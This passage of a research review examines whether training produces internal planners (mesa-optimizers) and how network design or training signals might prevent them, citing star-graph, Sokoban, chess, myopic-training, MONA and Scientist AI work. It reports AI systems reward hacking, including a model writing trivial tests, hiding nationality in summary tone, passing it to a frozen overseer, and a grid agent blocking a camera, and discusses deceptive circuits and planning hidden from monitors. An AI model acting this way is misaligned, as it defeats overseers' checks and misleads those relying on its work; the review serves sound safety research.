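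A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned chains of three steps but failed at four. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, which are at least thousands of times larger, managed five steps but failed at six. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026 that outsiders could not train further, did better than chance at up to seven steps when its prompt included examples. Extra size mainly helped models handle more branches rather than longer ones.

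The models have more trouble discovering the method than carrying it out. Models that had learned on five-step problems did better than chance on problems of up to eight steps, while models trained directly on eight steps never did. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the route backwards from the goal, the models solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates. With another technique, they gradually removed such written steps during training, and the small transformer could then solve six-step problems with two branches internally. Training can therefore teach a network a planning method that it would not have discovered unaided.

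The star graph is a limited test of search, since working backwards from the goal never involves a choice. It mainly measures how many dependent steps a model can learn to take before it answers. It is also unusually hard to learn, because a model gets no credit until it can do every step. Most real training is easier to learn from. Sokoban agents earn a point for each box they place, and chess positions include mates in one as well as mates in five. A network can learn the short cases first and extend the same method to longer ones.

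Training problems can also be too hard for a network to learn an exact method. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that decide whether two points are connected. It proves that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can always answer correctly if no connected points are more than $3^L$ steps apart, or 27 steps for three layers. If most training graphs stay within this limit, training favours the exact method. If most exceed it, training favours a rule of thumb based on how many links each point has. Restricting the data to graphs within the limit led ordinary transformers to learn the exact method too.

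Better performance from a larger model is not by itself a sign of search either. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports that larger models did better on new grid-shaped graphs but not on new graphs made of separate chains, although they fitted the training data almost perfectly in both cases. The paper attributes the improvement on grids to a shortcut, since points on a grid can be given something like coordinates.

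### What the pressure depends on

Task diversity makes planning more valuable, but only if the tasks need different responses. Chess has far more positions than any network could memorize, yet learned evaluations can handle much of the game without search. General assistants are a better case for premise 3 because their goals vary as well as their situations. More training on the same range of tasks can reduce the relative benefit of search. In the worked example, the best amount of search stays at $2N$ once the training budget is large enough to reach it, and any further training goes into tuning. The shrinking benefit of extra thinking time on medium Sokoban levels would fit this, although Taufeeque and colleagues lean towards a different explanation.

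Training on diverse tasks can push a system toward planning, and training it to predict people may do so too. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system trained to predict people may have to model how they choose between options, and could then use the same mechanism to make its own choices. This applies most directly to language models.

A longer horizon makes planning more valuable but harder to discover. The world-model theorem applies only to goals of more than one step, and its guarantee gets tighter as the number of steps grows. But if training rewards only the completed task, the first useful version of a plan may be too long for gradient descent to find. Intermediate rewards, easier versions of the task and examples of planning by people or programs all make plans easier to find, and developers have good reasons to supply them.

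A network with more capacity can represent more search procedures, but also more rules of thumb. Hubinger and colleagues expect a limit on size to favour compressed policies, such as search, over long lists of responses. This mixed effect of capacity may be why larger language models plan more in some tasks, while larger transformers gain little on graph problems.

**Available computation** has a clearer effect. A network that must answer quickly benefits more from work done during training, so Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to discourage mesa-optimization. They expect memory to encourage it, because a network can then save partial results and continue computing later. The Sokoban agents that paced to gain time show how valuable this continued computation can be.

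No experiment has varied all four conditions in one kind of system, and Bush and colleagues say the roles of network design and environment still need study. Premise 2 is plausible for the Sokoban agents, where planning has been shown to improve play, but it does not hold for all training. Premise 3 is most convincing for systems that pursue many goals over many steps and can write out their reasoning. In these systems, much of the pressure to plan may produce plans in the written reasoning, since models learn long plans there far more easily than within a single forward pass.

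## Preventing it by design of the network

Premise 4 of the argument is that preventive measures either fail or reduce capability too much. One group of measures changes the network's design to remove its means of planning, regardless of what the training rewards. A designer can leave out planning machinery, limit the network's depth, remove its memory, supply a search procedure by hand, or build a system that only makes predictions.

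### Leaving out the planner and the world model

The simplest measure is to give the network neither a planner nor a model of its environment. The Sokoban agents started with neither, but training still produced a planning procedure and part of a transition model.

If engineers leave out the planner, the general-purpose layers can still learn to plan, and the engineers lose a component they could have inspected, with an objective they had chosen. Leaving it out did not hurt performance in Sokoban, where the DRC beat networks with built-in planners. Leaving out the world model achieves even less if the system has to be good at many multi-step goals, because Richens and colleagues' theorem implies that one can then recover a world model from its choices.

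### Limiting serial computation

The steps of a plan depend on each other. A chess player, for example, can't judge a reply without knowing which move it answers. A network with $L$ layers computes in $L$ stages, one after another. If each step of a plan needs the result of the one before, and no shortcut combines them, the number of layers limits how long the plan can be. Making the layers wider doesn't raise this limit, because each layer computes all its numbers at the same time.

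Complexity theory describes this limit with TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve when the circuit's size grows only polynomially with the input (like $n^2$ rather than $2^n$). *Let Me Think!* (2025) draws on earlier proofs that a function in TC⁰ can approximate any transformer of fixed depth almost perfectly. Most theorists believe that many problems with efficient step-by-step solutions lie outside TC⁰. If so, a transformer of fixed depth can't solve those problems in a single pass for inputs of every size. Deciding whether two points in a graph are connected is probably one of these problems.

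*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that the width of a fixed-depth transformer would probably have to grow faster than any polynomial to escape this limit. Adding depth is far more effective, because the connectivity problem needs only a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the input adds a fixed number of layers. This agrees with the graph experiments described earlier, in which networks merged partial routes and covered distances that grew exponentially with depth. A limit on layers is therefore a weak limit on finding routes, though it is tighter for problems whose steps can't be merged in this way.

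These theorems concern inputs that grow without end, so they don't tell us what a particular network can do on a chessboard, which always has 64 squares. A count is more informative here. Suppose that every position offers 30 legal moves. The number of different lines of seven half-moves is then

$$30^7 = 21{,}870{,}000{,}000 \approx 2 \times 10^{10}.$$

Across its 15 layers, Leela's network computes 737,280 numbers (768 for each square in each layer). To examine every line in parallel, the network would have to use each number for almost 30,000 lines. It can't examine the lines one after another either, because it has only 15 layers.

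If the network considers only two moves in each position, however, $2^7 = 128$ lines remain, and if it considers one, there is a single line. It has to select these moves using judgement acquired in training. This fits Cruz's finding that moves as distant as the seventh half-move can affect Leela's choice. The depth limit thus rules out exhaustive search but allows selective look-ahead. A network that compared 128 lines by an objective it represents would still be a mesa-optimizer.

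A strict limit reduces performance on tasks that need many dependent steps. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which a language model with 6 billion parameters solved school mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell from 20.6 to 5.2 percent when researchers trained it to answer without intermediate steps. Newer models can probably do more in a single pass, but the 2026 paper's own results suggest that a limit would still hurt performance on tasks that require long serial computation. Writing out steps helped only on benchmarks of that kind, and not on tasks within TC⁰.

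Hubinger and colleagues also warn that if developers penalize running time, any mesa-optimizers that still arise may be worse aligned. A network with little time does better if it pursues a convenient proxy than if it works out how each action affects the base objective. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a dislike of pain instead of a wish to spread their genes. A child who wanted only to spread its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

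They also speculate that the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can't be a mesa-optimizer. Even if this is true, it doesn't help designers much, because gradient descent uses whatever layers it has rather than finding the shallowest circuit.

### Removing memory between steps

Without memory, a network loses any plan that it would have carried forward, along with the benefit of waiting.

A network without memory can still make a new plan at every step. When a Sokoban agent has placed two of its four boxes, the board shows which two remain. A network that finds a good plan from any board will find the rest of much the same plan on its next move, without remembering the plan it had before. The Sokoban ResNet has no memory but follows a plan, and networks of this kind solve almost as many levels as the DRC.

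Removing an agent's memory hurts its performance more when the environment hides information that the agent saw earlier, or when planning takes more computation than one pass allows. It therefore restricts planning most in long tasks with hidden information, where an assistant without memory would also be least useful.

An objective needs memory even less than a plan does. In Hubinger and colleagues' formula, the mesa-objective depends on the parameters $\theta$, which stay the same from step to step. A network with no memory between moves could therefore still pursue the same objective at every move.

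A network's surroundings can also serve as its memory. A language model may keep nothing from one conversation to the next, but within a conversation it reads all the earlier text, including its own. Software can save the model's notes and give them back to it in a later conversation. Whether an AI system is stateless therefore depends on the whole system, and anyone who deploys a stateless network can add external memory.

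### Supplying the search by hand

A different approach is to give the network a search procedure so that it doesn't have to learn one. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the learned part could provide only the objective, while ordinary code, such as Monte Carlo tree search, does the optimizing. The stronger the hand-written search, the less the network should gain by developing its own.

Their formula for dividing optimization between training and the network shows what this expectation assumes. Suppose that a hand-written search contributes $s$ bits in each instance, in addition to the $x$ bits from the network's own search and the instance's share of the tuning done in training. The best $x$ is then

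$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P-f(x)}{N} + x + s\right].$$

Since $s$ doesn't depend on $x$, the best $x$ is the same as before. Supplying a search reduces the pressure only if the two searches overlap, so that the network's own search adds less than $x$ once the supplied one is in place. This is plausible when the hand-written search can find the best action unaided, but less plausible when it needs guidance from the network.

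Leela is an example of the second case. It uses its network inside a tree search, but the network still learned to look ahead. The search can't examine every line, so it relies on the network to suggest promising moves, and these suggestions are better if they already take later moves into account. The network was also trained on search results, so it had look-ahead to imitate.

Leela is an imperfect test of Hubinger and colleagues' suggestion because its network proposes moves as well as evaluating positions. A network that only evaluated positions would have less to do, but training might still reward look-ahead in it, because whether a position is good depends on what can follow from it.

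Another advantage of hand-written search is that designers can choose what it optimizes. Hubinger and colleagues describe a system in which the network learns to predict the base objective and a separate optimizer acts on the predictions. Training then favours accurate predictions, even where an inaccurate one would have led to good behaviour. But the training data doesn't determine what the network will predict in unfamiliar situations, where a powerful optimizer may act on the network's mistakes.

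In chess, the measure's only drawback is a longer running time, and it makes play much stronger. Elsewhere, it requires a usable model of what actions lead to, and few of the tasks people want a general assistant to do come with one.

### Predictors that do not act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building an AI that explains the world without acting in it. This "Scientist AI" has two parts. A world model generates causal theories that could explain the data. A neural network, called the inference machine, estimates how probable an answer to a question is, averaging over the theories according to how well each is supported. In the long-term version, developers would train the system from scratch, because a language model trained on human text may have absorbed human drives.

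The proposal treats dangerous agency as a combination of intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. The Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but its only actions are probability estimates, and several design features are meant to keep it from having goals.

- **Fixed data.** Training compares the system's estimates with a fixed dataset and a fixed prior (the weights that theories have before any evidence). It never rewards an estimate for what happens after someone reads it.
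- **One right answer.** Each well-posed question has a single correct probability given the data and the prior. A perfectly trained system would have no freedom to choose an answer for its effects. This fails if a question assumes something impossible, because any probability is then consistent with training, so the system should reject such questions.
- **No memory.** The same question gets the same answer every time, whatever came before it.
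- **Hypothetical questions.** Users can ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the system's answer, which removes the incentive for self-fulfilling predictions.
- **Preference for short theories.** Every extra bit in a theory halves its prior probability. A theory that needed ten more bits to encode a hidden agenda would start out $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times less probable.

The last of these reasons applies to theories about the world, but not directly to the parameters of the inference machine, where a mesa-optimizer would arise. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a preference for short descriptions could even favour search in those parameters. The absence of memory doesn't rule out a mesa-optimizer either. Bengio and colleagues say that having a goal requires a persistent state to keep track of it, but a network's parameters persist.

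*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap more directly. They prepare the data so that the network, which they now call the Predictor, learns from "this person wrote that the Earth is flat" rather than "the Earth is flat". The Predictor then has to explain why people say things instead of imitating them. They also argue formally that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would make some specified harm too likely even with a safety check on its answers.

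The argument groups all possible Predictors by how well they score in training. Let $R$ be the largest proportion of dangerous ones in any group before training, and $C$ the largest factor by which training can increase that proportion. At every stage of training,

$$\Pr(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, for example, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be tiny because causing serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of risk. They expect $C$ to be small because training never rewards an estimate for its consequences. They answer the worry about mesa-optimizers in the same way, arguing that dangerous answers would have to form this rare pattern wherever they came from.

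The Sokoban results show why the grouping by score matters. A random network almost never contains machinery for extending plans, but training reliably produces it because it improves the score. Rarity before training therefore doesn't prevent a useful structure from emerging. The argument works only if dangerous Predictors are rare even among those that predict equally well. This is plausible for Predictors that systematically hide risks, since hiding risks makes their estimates worse, but not for planning in general. A Predictor might score better by searching internally for good explanations or by working through the plans of the people it is predicting.

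The proposal is mainly meant to allow planning while preventing the network from acquiring an objective about the world. It gives a reason to doubt the second half of premise 5, that planning grows into mesa-optimization. But nobody has measured $R$ or $C$. Training can also check the answers to only some of the questions that users might ask, so a Predictor that was misleading on a few others might lose very little in score. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a mesa-optimizer in the Predictor's parameters could, in principle, give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. There is also no finished algorithm for preparing the data, only a list of requirements.

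#### Is a predictor in use still a predictor?

In the LessWrong discussion of the 2025 paper, raymond d objected that it draws too sharp a line between agents and other systems. The paper calls a chess-playing AI goal-directed, but not an ordinary classifier. But one could train a classifier to rate chess moves, and it would become a player as soon as someone called its outputs moves. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer is a real example. It only rates moves, and it becomes a strong player once a short program picks the highest-rated one.

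One participant in the discussion replied that an agent's outputs are dangerous because they are selected to bring about some outcome, so the agent would change them if people planned to respond differently. A truthful predictor would give the same answer either way, so the fact that people act on its answers doesn't by itself make it an agent in the worrying sense. The same participant put training methods on a spectrum, from training a system for years on a company's share price to scoring a system immediately on its outputs and not on what they cause. The objector agreed that there is a spectrum and that the proposal probably moves away from agency, but doubted that the safeguards would hold for superhuman systems.

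Bengio and colleagues' 2026 argument for the Predictor's safety does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents built around the Predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an arrangement in which an external program receives the goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, and the Predictor estimates their consequences. People have built the planner and can inspect it. This reduces the need for hidden planning, as hand-written search was meant to do, but it reintroduces a system that acts.

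#### What it would cost

The post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system confined to observation will fall behind those that can explore, because correlations alone can't establish what causes what. One commenter replied that some assumptions about causes are easy to make, such as that causes usually precede their effects. The 2025 proposal partly addresses the problem by having the system suggest the experiments likely to reduce its uncertainty most. People would carry them out, and the results would go into the next dataset. This would supply evidence about causes, but more slowly than direct exploration. Nobody has yet built a full-scale Scientist AI, so it is unknown how much capability the design sacrifices.

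A participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that if a predictor needs much more computation than an agent to reach the same ability, the extra computation could itself make agency more likely. The net effect on the likelihood of agency would then depend on how capable people need the system to be.

A further problem is that the world is asking for agents with goals, as Bengio acknowledged in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He said that predictors could improve the monitoring of such agents in the short term. Monitoring would guard against mesa-optimizers without preventing them. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that this safeguard would be incomplete, because a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful model. If the filter were as capable as the model, it would be unclear why anyone should use the untrusted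 model at all.

### How written and latent reasoning give depth back

Even the Scientist AI would generate explicit explanations before settling on a probability, rather than rely on a single pass, which its designers compare to a quick intuition. Most developers of language models have made a similar choice, which largely removes the limit that a single pass puts on serial computation.

When a model writes a token, that token becomes part of the input for its next pass, so the result of the last layer can influence the first layer of that pass. A model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out a chain of up to 60,000 layer computations, although each pass has only 60. The table shows how the length of the written reasoning changes what transformers of fixed depth can compute in principle, with $n$ as the length of the input.

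| Length of written reasoning | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to $n$ | Every problem that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Every problem with a polynomial-time algorithm |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

The second row comes from *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, and the third from the survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026). The fourth follows from a result in *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) that a transformer writing $T$ tokens can simulate a circuit with $T$ components. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains the last row. The model uses its text like the tape of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, and carries out the machine's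 computation one step at a time.

These results show what a network could do with some setting of its parameters, but training might not produce that setting. Still, models do learn much of what the results show is possible. Xu and colleagues' models, for example, learned far longer routes by writing out the steps.

Written reasoning makes selective search practical, but not exhaustive search. If a line of seven half-moves took 20 tokens to write, writing out every line in the chess example would take over 400 billion tokens. The 128 selected lines would take about 2,600, which current models can easily produce. OpenAI's o1 and o3 popularized long written reasoning in 2024 and 2025, and it is now common in leading language models. A developer who gave it up to prevent planning would lose much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming.

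Written reasoning leaves a text people can read, although it may not fully reflect the computation behind it. Other designs restore depth without producing readable text. A recurrent-depth or looped transformer runs the same block of layers repeatedly before it outputs a token, as the DRC does before each move. Some latent-reasoning models feed their activations back in as input instead of a written word. Activations can carry far more information than a single token, which is one reason these designs attract interest.

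Geiping and colleagues proposed a recurrent-depth language model in 2025, and research on such models has grown quickly since. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) cites at least a dozen papers from 2026 on looped models and related designs. *Inside the Loop* (2026) cites work on looped or latent reasoning from four major machine learning conferences that year. These are research models, and it is unclear whether any leading commercial system uses such a design, since developers often keep their architectures secret.

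Some of this work adds loops to existing models. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026), a study of how looped models scale, cites a method by McLeish and colleagues for retrofitting recurrence to pretrained language models. Someone else can therefore add a loop to a fixed-depth model later if its parameters are public.

For a designer worried about hidden plans, the choice between these designs matters more than the number of layers. A fixed-depth model that reasons in writing can make long plans, but it has to write out many of the intermediate steps. A looped model can work through the same steps in its activations, where finding a plan takes the kind of probing and intervention that researchers needed for the Sokoban agents.

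## Preventing it through the training signal

A designer can change what training rewards without limiting the network's ability to plan. If planning no longer improves the score, gradient descent should stop producing it. But it is difficult to stop rewarding planning while still rewarding good performance on the task.

### Removing credit for later tokens

A language model's loss scores each prediction separately, but the predictions share computation. At every position in a text, a transformer computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that later positions can use through attention. The prediction at position 10 therefore depends partly on the hidden state at position 4. When gradient descent adjusts the model to improve the prediction at position 10, the gradient passes back through this dependence, so the update also changes the computation at position 4.

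Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, cut this path. To see what they removed, imagine that each position $i$ has its own copy $\theta_i$ of the parameters, although in practice all the copies equal $\theta$. Let $\ell_j$ be the expected loss on the prediction made at position $j$. The ordinary gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j,$$

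and the myopic gradient keeps only the terms in which $j = i$:

$$g_{\text{myopic}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_i.$$

With three positions, the ordinary gradient has six terms. Myopic training drops three of them: the credit that position 1 gets for helping with predictions 2 and 3, and the credit that position 2 gets for helping with prediction 3. A myopic model can still read its earlier hidden states, but training no longer adjusts them to help with later predictions.

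The experiment separates two reasons why a hidden state might help predict later tokens. Wu and colleagues call the first pre-caching, where the model computes something now because it will help later, even if it doesn't help with the present prediction. They call the second breadcrumbs, where the features that help most now also happen to help later. For example, a representation of the word "lawyer" helps to predict both the next word and the rest of the paragraph. Myopic training removes the incentive for pre-caching but doesn't affect breadcrumbs, so the performance gap between ordinary and myopic models measures how much pre-caching helps.

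#### A task that needs preparation

The researchers first built a task in which preparation is very valuable. At each step $n$, the network receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n.$$

When the switch is off, the network only has to repeat the current number. When it is on, the network needs the sum of the sines of the previous ten numbers. A two-layer network can do this easily if it computes each sine when the number arrives and adds up the stored values later. If it leaves the sines until they are needed, it has to compute all ten at once in a single layer.

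The table shows the error of each network, divided by $p$. A network that always answers zero scores 1.26.

| Chance that the switch is on (%) | Myopic training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.26 | 0.0074 |
| 30 | 1.03 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.096 |

Probes detected the sine of the current number in the first layer of the ordinary networks, although it was irrelevant to the current answer. They detected it even at $p = 0.01$, where a stored sine has about a 90 percent chance of never being needed ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$). The myopic networks did little better than always answering zero. Cutting the gradient therefore prevents this kind of preparation, but the networks then fail almost completely at tasks that depend on it.

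#### The cost on ordinary text

The gap between the myopic and ordinary models was much smaller on natural text. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design on passages of 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic model 3.40. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, rose from about 27 to 30. A model that could not read earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94 percent of the reduction in loss that context gave the ordinary model. The myopic model was slightly better at the start of a passage, where it could use all its computation for the next token, and then fell behind.

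To find out how much next-token accuracy the ordinary model gives up to help predict later tokens, the researchers trained another model that read the ordinary model's hidden states but only had to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, just 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so at this size the ordinary model seems to give up very little accuracy to prepare for later tokens.

The researchers compared the two kinds of training in Pythia, a family of open language models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upward, larger models lost more from myopic training. However, all the models began from ordinary pretrained versions, so the myopic ones had to unlearn habits that a model trained myopically from the start would never have had. The experiment therefore doesn't show how large the loss would be with myopic training from the start, and 2.8 billion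 parameters is small by current standards.

Myopic training hurts performance more on arithmetic than on prose. Models of GPT-2's size learned to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, the ordinary model was right 99 percent of the time and the myopic model 26 percent. In a separate test with numbers of up to five digits, the researchers padded the inputs with extra zeros. The ordinary model improved, apparently because it used the extra positions for computation, much as the Sokoban agents used pacing. The myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39 to 5 percent.

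#### A later test

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, repeated the comparison with very small models trained on children's stories. The myopic models had a loss of 3.29 and the ordinary ones 2.53, a far larger gap than in GPT-2. This complicates the idea that the increase in loss from myopic training depends mainly on model size. The data and method also differed. Wu and colleagues still let later predictions train the weights attention uses to read earlier hidden states, whereas Rofin and colleagues describe blocking that signal too. This stricter blocking may explain part of the larger gap.

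Myopic models can't easily learn a computation that needs several layers of attention, in which an early layer prepares something useful only to a later one. In one artificial task, a model had to predict the tokens that had most often followed the letter A in a random sequence. The natural solution is to mark each token that comes after an A, then count the marked tokens. While the sequence is still random, the marks don't help predict the next token, and no myopic model learned the task. The losses did not come from grammar, since probes could read parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well in both kinds of model.

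Rofin and colleagues also identified a mechanism that myopic training doesn't block. A transformer applies the same parameters at every position, so if it learns a feature that helps predict the next token at some positions, it also computes that feature at others where it isn't immediately useful. This sharing helped a model trained on the board game Othello represent squares that had no bearing on the next legal move. Pre-caching also contributed, but probably less.

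Rofin and colleagues suggest that most decodable look-ahead in language models doesn't come from pre-caching. In Gemma 2 2B, they estimated how much each feature affects later predictions compared with the next one. The features that matter most for later predictions contributed less than others to a simple decoder of tokens up to five positions ahead. Rofin and colleagues treat this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs and against implicit planning. It is good evidence about what a decoder picks up in ordinary text, but weaker evidence about planning, because a decodable future token need not be a plan, and rare plans for rhymes or programs would hardly affect an average over general text. The features with an unusually strong or weak influence on later tokens were often about code and other formal material.

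#### What survives

Myopic training removes credit for preparation that helps only at later positions, but many of the plans described earlier help predict the next token, so they still receive credit. When a model represents "accountant" in order to choose "an", the representation improves the next prediction. Myopic training keeps the term $\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i$, which reinforces this representation.

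Haiku's rhyme is a mixed case. Representing "rabbit" at the line break probably did little to predict the next word, "His", so most of the training signal for it must have come from later positions. A few words later, the same representation helped predict "like". A myopic model could compute the rhyme from the first line at that point, if it had enough layers to do so in one pass. It would not store the plan in advance, but it might still plan.

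This problem is general because Hanna and Ameisen require that, in backward planning, a represented future word influence the words before it. Myopic training still gives a plan more credit the more it influences the next word. Cutting the gradient therefore removes preparation more reliably than it removes planning.

The measure also applies only to next-token training. If developers later use reinforcement learning to reward a correct final answer, the reward makes every earlier token of the successful answer more likely, so earlier tokens are again credited for later results.

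### Short-sighted reward with far-sighted approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. It addresses reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. It targets schemes that need several steps, such as disabling a sensor and later exploiting its absence.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action $a$ in state $s_i$ to maximize the present reward plus the rewards expected later:

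$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right],$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) replaces the sum with an overseer's judgement:

$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer must give this approval without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can learn to make a good first move toward a distant goal only if the overseer can see in advance why the move is good.

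The researchers tried the method in three settings. In the first, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which were easy to pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. Under MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

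In the second setting, the same model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio" and an otherwise identical English teacher as having "very little disposable income". Changing only the nationality made this model's decisions much less accurate, but made no difference under MONA.

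The third setting was a small grid on which an agent pushes a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Agents that optimized over many steps learned to block it, but the fully short-sighted agent did not. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives rates for a neural-network version of this test. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to hacking in 91.5 percent of cases, while MONA led to none and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9 percent. These rates come from data the original researchers released, so they are not an independent replication.

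#### How far the result depends on the overseer

In the grid experiments, the approval came from a value function for the desired behaviour, which a real overseer would not have. Farquhar and colleagues added noise to it and found that the agent could still behave well, although it had to optimize over more than one step when the approval was very noisy. Heath replaced the exact approval with learned classifiers. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the intended task in only 11.9 percent of cases. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it avoided hacking mostly because it had learned so little.

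The method stops working when approval depends on outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish the task and based approval on the score of its decision. The agent quickly learned to pass the nationality to the frozen copy. At the extreme, an overseer who watched the whole episode and calculated approval from the result would be recreating ordinary reinforcement learning.

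#### The incentive and the ability

Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while MONA gives it an incentive to control only the immediate state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. Under MONA, a scheme that raises reward three steps later gives the agent no extra reward at the first step unless the overseer approves of that step. The agent can still gain from misleading the overseer within a single step.

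The proof concerns what training rewards, not what the trained network computes. The researchers say that MONA gives no guarantee, since an agent might happen upon the first step of a scheme because that step also scores well immediately, or it might carry over tendencies from earlier training. They also cite Richard Ngo's objection that a model may learn to optimize internally even when its training is short-sighted.

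A more direct reason to expect planning to survive is that far-sighted approval favours actions for their expected consequences, so a network that can predict those consequences will get approval more easily. Leela learned look-ahead from the results of a search, and a network trained with MONA could learn to reproduce an overseer's foresight in the same way. A single step can also be a long piece of text or a whole program, which leaves plenty of room for planning within the step.

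None of the three experiments examined the agents' internal workings. The main version of the grid experiment could not have found a mesa-optimizer anyway, because its agent was a table of values.

MONA's drawback is that it can miss good strategies that overseers don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would be unlikely to discover such a move. MONA can still do more than imitate experts. If approval reflects how well an expert would do after each action, a perfectly optimized MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. In January 2025, before the more serious incidents of 2026, the researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, where they thought monitoring was enough.

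### Penalties on length and running time

Training can also penalize the program a network implements, and the effect depends on whether the penalty applies to the program's length or its running time.

Suppose a system faces 10,000 situations and must pick the best of 1,024 plans in each. It could store the answers, which takes 10 bits per situation, or it could search by evaluating every plan when a situation comes up. Assume the search program takes 2,000 bits to write down and 50 steps to evaluate each plan.

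| | Stored answers | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the program | 100,000 bits | 2,000 bits |
| Steps per decision | about 14, to look up the entry | 51,200 |

The figures are invented, but Hubinger and colleagues expect the same pattern, in which a penalty on length favours the search and a penalty on running time favours the stored answers. This is a problem for designers because training already contains several pressures toward short descriptions. Hubinger and colleagues list penalties on parameter size, weight sharing between parts of a network, and a general tendency of neural networks to fit simple functions.

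A time penalty is harder to apply. A standard transformer runs all its layers for every token whether or not it is planning, so the penalty has no effect unless the network can stop early or write less. If the model reasons in writing, a per-token penalty might shorten its written plans, but it would also reward the model for doing more of its planning in its activations, where people can't read it.

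No experiment has tested either penalty as a way of preventing mesa-optimizers. Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban agents kept pacing even though they lost points for each move. This weakly suggests that a modest time penalty need not remove planning if the planning gains more points than the penalty takes away.

#### Minimal circuits

Hubinger and colleagues apply a purer form of the idea behind time penalties when they conjecture that the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can't be a mesa-optimizer. They suggest the same of the smallest circuit. A circuit is made of simple logic gates, each of which runs once. Unlike a program, it can't loop, so a search over 1,024 plans may need separate gates to evaluate each plan. A small circuit therefore does little work, whereas a short program may do a great deal. So the conjecture can include the smallest circuits even though a penalty on program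 length favours search.

People are particularly interested in whether such a circuit could be deceptive, meaning that it pursues another objective but behaves well in training to avoid being changed. Intuitively, it seems that it could not, because a deceptive circuit needs gates to work out when to behave well, and a circuit that simply did the task could leave them out. But this assumes that doing the task directly always takes fewer gates than doing it by way of another objective. For a problem with no shortcut, the smallest circuit may itself have to search, and then the conjecture looks doubtful even for mesa-optimizers that are not deceptive.

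Hubinger and colleagues offer no proof of the conjecture, which they call speculative.

### Training against a detector

Since researchers can sometimes detect plans with probes, a designer might penalize whatever the probe finds. If $D$ measures how strongly a detector registers planning, training would then minimize

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda D,$$

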